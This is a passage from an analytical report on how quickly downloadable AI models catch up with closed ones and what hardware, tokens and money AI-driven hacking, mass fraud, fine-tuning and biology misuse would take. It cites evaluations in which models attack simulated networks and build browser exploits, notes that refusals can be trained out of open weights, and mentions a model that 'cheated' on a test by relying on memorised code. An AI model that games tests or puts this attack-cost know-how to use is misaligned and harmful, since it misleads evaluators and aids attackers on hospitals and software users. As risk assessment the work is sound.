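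It is harder to tell whether the gap is closing. AISI's range fell between 2025 and 2026, but Epoch AI's average rose slightly, from three months (January 2023 to October 2025) to four (early 2026). Raschka's figures show no clear trend. At release, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, DeepSeek R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95 and K3.1 Pro was 64. Old tests are little help in comparing models over long periods because they become too easy. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* judges Llama 2, from 2023, by four benchmarks that suited the frontier models of the time, some of which used simple multiple-choice questions. Two models that get nearly everything right on such a test may still differ greatly on harder work.

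It seems reasonable to plan for a lag of four to seven months in hacking. The best supported estimate of K3.1 Pro's lag in general ability is three months, but an assessor who worries that the model was tuned to benchmarks should add several months.

### Smaller machines and compressed models

These lags apply to models that need at least a large desktop computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that can run on one gaming GPU matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks. Epoch AI had published no update by the end of October 2026.

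A general capability index gives a rough estimate of how far a model that fits on a gaming GPU trails closed models. A 35-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, released in February 2026, scored 144.9. At 4.5 bits per weight, it takes up about 20 GB, which fits on a 24 GB gaming GPU. Its score lies between those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0, February 2025) and OpenAI's o3 (147.3, April 2025), so it was 10 to 12 months behind. The estimate is loose because the uncertainty range for the Qwen model runs from 141.0 to 151.4. The score is also for the version Alibaba hosts, and a copy compressed to fit on a GPU would probably score slightly lower.

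Going from a gaming GPU to a machine that can hold GLM-5.3 or K3.1 Pro therefore gains the owner something like half a year.

Heavy compression puts a downloadable model further behind the best closed ones. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the leading closed models gained about eight points on Epoch AI's general index in eight and a half months, or roughly one point a month. At that rate, a compressed version that scores three points below the original is about three months further behind. To estimate this added lag, an assessor has to run the benchmarks on the compressed version itself, because Unsloth's next-token comparison for K3 can't be converted into index points.

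Compressing the best model to fit a server may not be the owner's best choice. A server with eight H200s can hold K3.1 Pro only at about 2.5 bits per weight, but it can hold Ergo in the four-bit version that Amazon published. K3.1 Pro is about three months ahead of Ergo on Raschka's measure. If compression reduces its performance by more than that lead, Ergo is the better choice.

### Models that developers have not released

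Raschka compared open-weight models only with closed models that the public could use, and he notes that developers of the closed models may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Epoch AI describes a similar limitation in its own estimate, because closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and a model without enough public test results gets no score.

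Unreleased models affect how long defenders have had to prepare, which is why AISI considers the lag important, but they do not change what an attacker can do with downloaded weights. If a developer has a model for two months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it three months after the release, the ability has existed for five months. Defenders can use the first two months only if the developer gives them early access or at least warns them.

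### Why cheaper hardware does not close the gap

The leading AI developers can stay ahead even as computing gets cheaper and each particular ability spreads. Pilz, Heim and Brown explain why in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), which describes two effects of better chips and algorithms. The access effect is that training a model to a given level costs less, so more organisations can afford it. The performance effect is that the biggest spenders also get more for their money.

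Suppose the cost of training a model to any given level of capability halves every year, and one company spends $1 billion a year on training while another spends $100 million. The smaller company can afford to match the larger one's current model once costs have fallen tenfold, which takes 3.3 years because 2^3.3 ≈ 10. By then, the larger company can afford a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start. The lag stays at 3.3 years as long as neither company changes its spending, however cheap computing becomes.

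Evaluators observe far shorter lags. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, a figure it labels speculative, and that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ to train Kimi K2.5, about an eleventh as many. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, an elevenfold reduction would take three and a half years.

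Either costs fall much faster than in the example, or the followers have advantages besides cheap computing. They can read published research, hire people who know what worked, and distil the leaders' models. Some of their apparent progress may come from tuning to benchmarks. If the leaders published less and made distillation harder, the lag might lengthen even as hardware got cheaper.

Pilz, Heim and Brown address who can train a model, but people who download a model don't need to train it. Developers decide which models these people can download, and the price of hardware determines which of those they can run. If every developer of large open-weight models stopped releasing them, the lag would grow by a month every month, even if a computer that could run them cost no more than a phone.

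Even if the lag stays constant, an open-weight model skilled enough to break into a poorly defended hospital can be used to do so, however far ahead the best closed models are. That lead helps mainly if defenders use it, for instance by finding and fixing the hospital's weaknesses first. Pilz, Heim and Brown therefore want the largest developers to look for dangerous abilities and share what they learn, and governments to prepare for such abilities to become widespread.

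### When models like Claude Mythos become widely runnable

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model that Lambert discussed. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company expected other models to eventually match Mythos Preview's hacking ability, but gives no date for that expectation. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that restricting such models no longer served a purpose. AISI wrote more cautiously in July that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

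Adding AISI's lag of four to seven months to April gives a date between August and November 2026, and that forecast would have been about right. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. At the end of September, Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, wrote that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". GLM-5.3 scored slightly lower than Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, with 160 points to 165. K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, and the model matched the later Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

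GLM-5.3 fits on one large Mac and K3.1 Pro on four, so small businesses and some individuals can already run models close to Mythos Preview. If small models lag by the 10 to 12 months estimated above, a model that runs on a gaming GPU would reach that level between February and April 2027. This date is much less certain, because the lag estimate is based on general benchmarks and small models may be worse at long attacks.

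By the same arithmetic, open-weight models would match October's leading closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, between about February and May 2027. Both closed models scored 171 on the cybersecurity index. This estimate assumes that developers keep releasing their best weights and the next gap takes as long to close as earlier ones did. A lag measures only gaps that have already closed, so it can miss a sudden jump by the closed models or a policy change by the few companies that release the largest open ones.

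## How much computing a harmful task takes, and where fleets still matter

Four Macs running Kimi K3 at 14.7 tokens per second are fast enough for some harmful tasks and far too slow for others. An assessor can work out how long a task would take by dividing the estimated number of tokens it needs by that speed.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives a rule of thumb for the number of tokens a task takes, based on 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks. For each task, AISI compared the fewest tokens that any tested model needed with the time a skilled person would take. A model needs thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's. These figures are only a rough guide, because the number of tokens in AISI's fitted trend grows at most in proportion to human time. A 40-hour week of work should therefore take no more than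 40 times as many tokens as an hour, rather than the thousand times that the rule of thumb implies.

### Advice, search and volume

Some misuse consists of asking a model for advice and acting on it. K3 might use 10,000 tokens to answer one hard question, which would take 11 minutes on the four Macs. A hundred such questions would take 19 hours. Computing hardly limits this kind of misuse, even on slow machines. The limits are what information the model contains, whether it will answer, and whether the person can carry out the instructions.

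Extra computing can improve advice, but the gain depends on the subject. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six closed models with far more tokens per question than evaluators normally allow. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, going from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, going from 64,000 to 5 million added about 12 points, though the gain varied widely between models. The gain was 15 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 8 when it did not. People asking for dangerous advice usually have nobody to check the answers, so the 8-point gain is the better guide to how much extra computing would help them.

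In a search, the model tries things until something works, such as when it looks for a flaw in a program or a way into a network. This takes millions of tokens, and extra tokens help because the model can run its code and see what happens. Models solved about 8% of AISI's narrow hacking tasks only when they could use more than 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. AISI also estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models have an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that take a human about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they have the same success rate on tasks that take a human about 14 hours. Time and money limit a search, and at some point the model stops making progress however long it runs.

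Volume means doing something simple to many people, such as sending each of them a personalized fraudulent message. If each message takes 500 tokens, a million messages a day would take 500 million tokens, or about 5,800 per second. Openzeka measured 1,759 tokens per second on a server with eight B300s, so this would take four such servers, which would cost about $160,000 a month in total. The four Macs could write about 2,500 messages a day. K3 would need many more than 500 tokens per message because it always reasons before it answers, but a fraudster has little reason to use such a large model for such simple writing.

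So even a million personal messages a day does not take a fleet. A large fraud operation probably runs short of other things first, such as email accounts and phone numbers that spam filters have not blocked, and ways to collect the money without getting caught.

### One simulated attack on four Macs

AISI's cyber ranges are a good test of how much computing search takes, because the institute gives each model up to 100 million tokens per run. In the 32-step range, called The Last Ones, no model that AISI tested reached the end on a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

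Running K3, the four Macs would need 79 days to write all 100 million tokens, at 14.7 tokens per second, or about five days to read them, at 238 per second. A real run is far closer to the second case because agents read many more tokens than they write.

An agent resends the whole transcript of its work each time it asks the model for another command, and the transcript's tokens count toward the 100 million limit every time. McFadyen and colleagues describe the setup for the hacking tests as nearly identical to that of their main experiments, in which the software replaced the earlier part of the transcript with a summary whenever the transcript passed 130,000 tokens. The transcript might therefore average about 70,000 tokens, in which case the limit allows about 1,400 commands. If the model writes 700 tokens per command, including its reasoning, it writes about 1 million tokens in total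 and reads the other 99 million.

The model has already processed nearly all of those 99 million tokens, and need not process them again if they are still in the cache, as almost 90% were in Umans' test. The table shows how much caching matters. The server times assume one run at a time, at the 101 tokens per second that Openzeka measured for one user. The server's reading speed is a rough estimate from SemiAnalysis' figures.

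| How the 100 million tokens divide | Four Macs | One server with eight B300s |
|---|---|---|
| All written | 79 days | 11 days |
| All read, none from the cache | 5 days | Under an hour |
| 1 million written, 99 million read, none from the cache | 5.6 days | About 3 hours |
| 1 million written, 99 million read, 90% from the cache | 1.3 days | Under 3 hours |

AISI does not publish the actual split between tokens read and written, but its costs limit how many could have been written. It reports that a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with either Claude Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. Anthropic's list prices for these models were $5 per million tokens read, $25 per million written and $0.50 per million reread from the cache. Without a cache, reading 99 million tokens and writing 1 million would have cost $520, so most of the tokens must have come from the cache. If all 100 million had, they would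 have cost $50, leaving $35 for everything else, enough for at most 1.4 million written tokens. The four Macs could write that many in 27 hours, so the estimate of 1.3 days looks about right and may be slightly too long.

The estimate has some weak points. The Macs' speeds are for a compressed K3, which may be worse at hacking than the original. K3 may also write more per command than the Claude models did, and Macs read more slowly as the transcript gets longer. Even if the task takes three or four days, a patient attacker with one target could wait that long. An assessor who calculates the time by dividing the token limit by the writing speed will be wrong by a factor of about 60.

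K3 built the web app on the same cluster in about four hours, generating at most about 210,000 tokens. According to MindStudio, a cloud service using closed models built the same app in 15 minutes.

### Renting a server for many attacks at once

A rented server is most useful for running several attacks at once. Running one alone would take just under three hours and cost about $150 at DataPacket's rate of $55 an hour. Cache memory may limit the server to 16 long agent sessions at a time, which is how many SGLang's developers fit on similar hardware before they improved the software.

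Openzeka measured a speed of 27 tokens per second for each of 64 users. At that speed, the server could run 16 attacks at once in about 11 hours, at a cost of about $38 per attack. It could run about a thousand attacks in a month, compared with about 24 for the four Macs. Either could be used to attack a particular company, but only the server could get through a list of hundreds of companies before they had time to fix a newly discovered flaw.

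### What the institute's prices mean

AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run costs $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, both open-weight models. It based these estimates on the developers' own list prices, but it ran the models through other hosts and notes that the real costs may vary. A list price includes the seller's profit or loss, and it depends on the discount for cached tokens and on how many customers share each server.

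An attacker who owns the hardware pays for the machines and their electricity. Four Macs like those that Creative Strategies tested draw less than 450 watts, so a 1.3-day run would use about 14 kilowatt-hours, or roughly $2 of electricity. Four new 256 GB Macs cost $43,196, or $39 a day over three years. That is about $50 per run if they are in constant use. An attacker would save little or nothing by buying the machines, so the reason to buy them would be privacy.

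A low price per run doesn't help if the run fails. DeepSeek V4 Pro's $1.19 run, for example, got less far into the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Irregular, an AI security company that worked with AISI, proposes a better measure, cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, this cost falls at first as the token limit rises, because attempts that would have run out of tokens now succeed. It rises again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. With a limit of 50 million tokens, the average attempt at one of AISI's narrow tasks cost about $10, and none cost more than $60.

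On narrow tasks that both models solved every time, the cost per attempt is also the cost per success. AISI found that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In a separate comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. An open-weight model is therefore much cheaper for work it can already do reliably, but its cost per success is infinite on a network it never gets through.

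### Trying again

If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Repeated attempts can make a fairly unreliable model dangerous. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes the institute's results for a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. At a 30% success rate, the chance of at least one success is 66% in three independent attempts, 83% in five and 97% in ten.

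These figures rest on the assumption that an attacker loses only tokens when an attempt fails. AISI says its ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, a failed attempt may alert someone who then blocks the attacker's way in. Repeated attempts work better against something the attacker can copy and study on their own computers, such as a program anyone can download.

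The formula also goes wrong when p is an average over targets of different difficulty. Fasano and colleagues tested GLM-5.3 with 410 attempts spread over a few dozen software flaws. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model makes ten attempts at each of 41 flaws and succeeds 41 times, an average of 10%. If all the flaws were equally hard, the formula would give 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%, so the model should exploit about 27 of them. But the successes might instead be eight on each of five easy flaws and one on a sixth. The model would then have exploited only six flaws, or 15%, and another ten attempts at each would probably add few more.

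The error is always in this direction because repeated attempts at an easy flaw mostly produce successes the attacker no longer needs, while repeated attempts at a very hard one produce nothing. An assessor should calculate the chance of success for each target separately and then average the results. That average describes the risk to the owner of a typical program. If an attacker will take any victim, the risk depends instead on how many easy targets there are, and six may be enough.

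Attempts at a single target can also fail for the same reason every time. McFadyen and colleagues let models keep submitting answers until they began to repeat themselves or ran out of tokens. On three of the five benchmarks where they did this, 92% to 100% of the unsuccessful runs ended because the model was repeating itself.

They also compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. Splitting the tokens across ten runs raised the success rate from 66% to 72% on TerminalBench, a test of work at a computer's command line, and from 67% to 70% on a software engineering test. Newer models gained less, and Opus 4.6 did worse on TerminalBench with ten short runs. The comparison left out the hacking tests, but the other tests that use tools are similar enough to suggest that one long run works about as well as many short ones for hacking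 too. If so, the owner of a single slow machine would need more time but have nearly the same chance of success.

### What still takes a fleet

Training a frontier model remains far out of reach for a private owner. A server with eight B300s can do about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ operations per second at 16-bit precision. If it sustained 40% of that, a good rate for a training run, it would take about 25 years to do the 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5, and nearly 300 years to do the number it estimates for GPT-5. The server also has far too little memory for training at this scale.

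Large reinforcement-learning runs can be just as demanding. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Most of the computing goes into the attempts. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites reports that xAI used about as much computing for this stage of Grok 4 as for the initial training, roughly 10²⁶ operations. The server would need more than 400 years for that. Ord adds that Grok 4 does not seem to have improved much as a result, so a group with little computing cannot count on reinforcement learning to catch up.

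Serving millions of people at once also takes a fleet. This matters to a company with customers or a state that wants to hold long conversations with a large part of another country's population, but few criminals need to serve so many people.

Teams of hundreds of agents often don't belong in this category. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a search for unknown enzymes in which the company's scientists gave only high-level direction. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that agents running Claude Mythos 5 worked through a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for 21.5 hours, in 949 sessions. They picked out about 200,000 groups of enzymes and filed 19 reports for people to review.

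All this took 215.6 million tokens, about twice the limit for one of AISI's simulated attacks. The average session used about 227,000 tokens, and all the sessions together averaged 2,800 tokens per second. At Openzeka's measured rate, a single rented server could have generated all of them in a day and a half. If most of the tokens were earlier text being reread, as in the hacking runs, the four Macs would have needed about three days. An assessor should therefore ask how many tokens a team of agents uses, because the number of agents is a poor guide to the hardware needed.

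A team of agents needs a lot of hardware if each agent has a long job and they all have to finish soon. Running 950 agents at 16 per server, with each making one 100-million-token attack within 11 hours, would take about 60 servers, or 480 GPUs in total. The rent would be around $36,000 if a company rented them out by the hour, but 60 free servers would be hard to find at short notice, and the order would be conspicuous. A single server could do the same work in about 27 days.

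The tools the agents use can need more chips than the agents themselves. In an experiment described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, Claude models designed small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Anthropic gave them up to 12,500 H100-hours in a 48-hour session, equivalent to about 260 GPUs running throughout. Claude used existing open-source programs to design the proteins and predict how they would fold, and such programs normally run on GPUs. At Lambert's guess of $10,000 a day for 100 H100s, the full allowance would have cost about $52,000. A university or a well-funded group could afford that, though again a supplier would notice. Someone whose planned misuse depends on simulation or protein design may still have to rent computing for those tools, even if he has his own copy of the language model.

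### Changing a model instead of building one

Modifying a downloaded model takes little computing, as a rough calculation shows. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, compared with two for reading a prompt. Training K3 on ten million tokens of examples, or about 7.5 million words, would therefore take 10⁷ × 6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹ = 6.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, about a millionth of the computing that went into training K2.5. In principle, the server with eight B300s could do this in 15 minutes. Even at a tenth of the assumed efficiency, it would take less than two and a half hours and cost about $130.

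Memory is the bigger obstacle. Updating every weight usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the software has to keep a precise copy of each weight and several running figures for it. For K3 this comes to 45 TB, or 20 servers. People usually avoid this by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones. This takes little memory beyond what the model already uses, so a single server might be enough. This is an estimate, and getting the software to work on a model of K3's size would take considerable skill.

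Training on a small set of examples can change a model's manner or how often it refuses more easily than it can teach the model a difficult new skill. To teach such a skill, someone might use reinforcement learning on a modest scale. A run of 100,000 attempts, each 100,000 tokens long, would generate 10 billion tokens. This would take one server 66 days and cost about $88,000, not counting the training steps between attempts. Most individuals couldn't spend that much, but a criminal group could afford it. The training would also require a program that can score the attempts automatically, which is easier to write for hacking than for most other harms.

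### Does more computing per task favour whoever has more chips?

Ord's argument that extra inference makes stolen or downloaded weights less valuable is weakest for someone who needs only a few tasks done well, such as learning how to obtain a chemical or biological weapon. Ord suggests that a user might use 100,000 times the usual inference on a few important tasks. More models would then be good enough, including older and smaller ones that an assessor might have ruled out. Ord also notes that the gains often stop after inference has increased by a few orders of magnitude, and the HealthBench result suggests that for some kinds of advice they stop almost immediately.

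For hacking, the evidence since then supports the basic idea that more computing increases ability. AISI found that each doubling of the number of tokens adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which is about five points for each of 4.6 doublings. A thousand times as many chips would allow ten more doublings, which at that rate would raise the success rate from 30% to about 80%.

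In practice the advantage on a single target is probably smaller. One conversation does not run much faster on a thousand servers than on one, so the owner of a fleet cannot make a run a thousand times longer and still finish it the same day. The extra chips have to run separate attempts, which added little on the tests most like hacking. Even with a draft model, a single server runs K3 less than 30 times as fast as the four Macs. Beyond that speedup, a fleet mainly lets its owner attack, or defend, more targets at the same time.

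The other reply to Ord is that the price of any given ability keeps falling. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined benchmark results with prices from April 2024 to late 2025 and found that the cost of reaching a given score on science and mathematics tests fell by a factor of five to ten per year. The fall was about 31-fold for the models with the highest science scores and only 1.7-fold for those with the lowest. The paper's software engineering test is its most relevant to hacking, but it included so few models that the data are consistent with no fall in cost.

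Part of that decline comes from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, which don't help someone running a model on his own machines. Memory prices have even risen. To isolate the rest, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models and adjusted for the fall in hardware prices. They found a remaining improvement of about threefold per year, which they attribute to better algorithms. The owner of the four Macs gets this improvement by downloading a newer model. If it continues, a hacking job that takes the Macs 1.3 days now will take about ten hours in a year and less than four in two years.

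Gundlach and colleagues also found that the total cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose, because developers kept releasing larger models that reason for longer. The same data can therefore support Ord or his critics, depending on whether a harm requires a fixed level of ability or the best available. Breaking into a hospital that never updates its software requires a fixed level, so it gets cheaper every year. An attacker looking for a flaw in a web browser has to find it before the browser's developers do, so the side with more chips keeps its advantage. Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. An attacker with four Macs could not search on nearly that scale, though he might not need to if some of those flaws are still unpatched.

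## What tests and incidents show about dangerous abilities in downloadable models

How much computing a harmful task takes matters only if the model can do the task. There is far more evidence about models' abilities in hacking than in biology or chemistry, because a program can quickly check whether an exploit works, whereas someone has to test a biological or chemical procedure in a laboratory. Nearly all of the evidence comes from tests, and investigators have publicly traced very few real attacks to models that the attackers ran themselves.

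### Kimi K3 against the leading closed models

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. The two government institutes based it on two tests.

ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The benchmark awards up to 16 points per flaw for effects ranging from a crash to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can make the program run any instructions they like.

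K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76% for the leading US models. The gap between K3 and the US models was wider at the top of the scale, which is arbitrary code execution. K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading US models achieved it on 20 on average. An attacker usually needs arbitrary code execution to take over a computer, so K3's 32% score overstates how useful it is to an attacker.

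The other test was The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated company network. On average, K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the leading US models to step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The 10% figure is a very rough estimate, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate of anything from under 1% to about 45%. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone has given it a way in. They add that their network was deliberately built with a path from start to finish, which a real network may not have.

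The institutes tested the US models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off, to find out the most they could do. Paying customers get the safeguarded versions, so the 76% is more than most people could get out of the closed models. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting anything in the tests, so its 32% is roughly what a member of the public could get out of it.

Press coverage at a model's launch is a poor substitute for testing. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that GLM-5.2 rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at working as an agent. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, it scored 21% on ExploitBench, against 38% for Opus 4.8 and 41% for GPT-5.5. On a set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles, it scored 39%, against 48% for Opus 4.8 and 71% for GPT-5.5.

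### GLM-5.3

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a much smaller model than K3, narrowed the gap in hacking ability between downloadable and closed models a month after K3's release. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. A model's size is therefore a poor guide to its hacking ability.

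Japan's AI Safety Institute (separate from the British AISI) had to revise its view of open-weight models within a month. On 2 October it reported that they had gained only a limited ability to write advanced exploits. It had tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had already replaced. On 30 October it published results for GLM-5.3. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that the new model's attack-code capability was more than double its predecessor's.

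In the institute's first run on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, less than its predecessor. According to the logs, it never submitted anything for grading on 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute then changed three settings that control how the test software handles the model's reasoning, and the average rose to 8.34 with the same weights. An evaluator who had stopped after the first run would have called the model harmless, even though an attacker would have kept adjusting the settings until it worked. The institute warns that failing to observe an ability under one set of conditions does not show that an open-weight model lacks it.

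| Model | Tested by | ExploitBench score | Flaws (of 41) with arbitrary code execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | 21% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | 32% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | 33% | At most 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | CAISI | 38% | – |
| GLM-5.3 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | 52% | 7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | CAISI | 57% | – |
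| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, best of three attempts | 61% | – |
| Leading US models, average | UK AISI and CAISI | 76% | 20 |

The scores for GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are close, but counting the best of three attempts raises a score, so CAISI's two figures may not be directly comparable. Running all 41 tasks took the Japanese institute about 74 hours and cost an estimated $679. GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution in seven cases and gained control of the program's next instruction in an eighth. The institute puts all eight in its top category, which works out to about $85 per exploit.

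None of this amounts to breaking into a browser, because the institute ran V8 by itself, without the protections that surround it in Chrome. The flaws were also public, so GLM-5.3's training data may have included analyses of them, or even finished exploits.

Anthropic's own tests gave similar results. In the 410 attempts by Fasano and colleagues, GLM-5.3 built a working exploit 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and its report indirectly recommends them by contrasting their safeguards with Z.ai's, which is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere. The results from the Japanese institute, which has no model to sell, are consistent with Anthropic's.

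Irregular's tests required longer attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which the model had to choose a route through a simulated network and recover when something failed. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three of the 13 at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. Completing a scenario at least once is a low bar, because the model may have failed it on most attempts.

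Irregular also planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, code the model had memorised in training contributed to the result, sometimes as an early clue and sometimes as confirmation of an existing finding. A model that has memorised the original code can detect the planted change. Memorisation helps much less with real undiscovered flaws, which are usually in the original code, so high scores on such tests may exaggerate a model's ability to find new flaws. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this, because the memorised code is stored in the model's weights.

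### Working exploits for Firefox

The best evidence that GLM-5.3 can attack real software comes from Epoch AI. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model compromised all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, it built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer. It used only information that was public when that version came out, including security fixes that Mozilla, the browser's developer, had published but not yet delivered to users.

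Each success cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest success took 12 hours. This test went well beyond the Japanese institute's, because the exploits had to get past the protections of a complete browser.

The $1,000 figure is not a reliable price for a Firefox exploit, for two reasons. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research as a whole, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A criminal would not need all of that, but would probably spend more than $1,000 before the first success. The six successes were also not independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions all relied partly on one previously unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported the flaw and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, which should make the next attack harder.

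Epoch AI also spent around $100,000 trying to do the same to Chrome and failed. Ament and colleagues do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger model might succeed. They mention Kimi K3.1 Pro as one such model, though its weights were not yet out.

Attackers who run the model on their own hardware may also be too slow, because Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week and an exploit that takes a month to build is useless by the time it is finished. By the Japanese institute's figures, 11.3 million GLM-5.3 tokens cost $3.70, so $1,000 would buy about 3 billion. That is 30 times the token limit for one of AISI's simulated attacks. Four Macs running K3 would take about 1.3 days to reach that limit, so at the same speed they would need about 40 days to build a Firefox exploit with 3 billion tokens. GLM-5.3 should run faster than K3, but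 it would have to be nearly six times as fast to finish within a week.

One rented server with eight B300s could finish in time. It would take about a day if the work can be split among 16 sessions, or just under four days if it can't, and cost roughly $1,200 to $5,000. These estimates are rough because they assume the work divides between reading and writing as it did in AISI's tests. But they suggest that desktop machines are much better suited to exploiting old flaws that a victim hasn't fixed than to attacks that must finish before a weekly update. An attacker in a hurry could instead pay a provider to host the model. Epoch AI presented the task as a security exercise, and none of the providers it used refused.

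### Biology and chemistry

Most tests of downloadable models measure only whether a model answers dangerous questions correctly, which is a different ability from helping someone succeed in a laboratory.

Open-weight models have almost caught up with closed ones in textbook science. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 got 91% on a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, while Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 got between 91% and 96%. The test is too easy and too public to separate the models well, but an assessor should not assume that a model several months behind in hacking is equally far behind in chemistry knowledge.

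CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions. The model answered more of them than the US models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so a detailed wrong answer would have scored well. The test therefore shows how readily the model answers, but not how much a user could learn from it. Refusals matter less once the weights are public, because anyone who has them can remove the refusals.

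*An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about an earlier Moonshot model. On questions with both peaceful and harmful uses, K2.5 was about as capable as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but it refused far fewer requests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI gave a version of it extra training to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a determined misuser might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that this version still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, it was perhaps slightly ahead of other open-weight models of the time.

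That result is now mainly of historical interest because the best open-weight models have overtaken o3, but the method is still useful. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only as Z.ai released it, with the model's own safeguards in place, so its findings better reflect what an ordinary user could do with the model than what someone determined to remove those safeguards could do.

The best evidence about laboratory work comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). It gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. About half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the other group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

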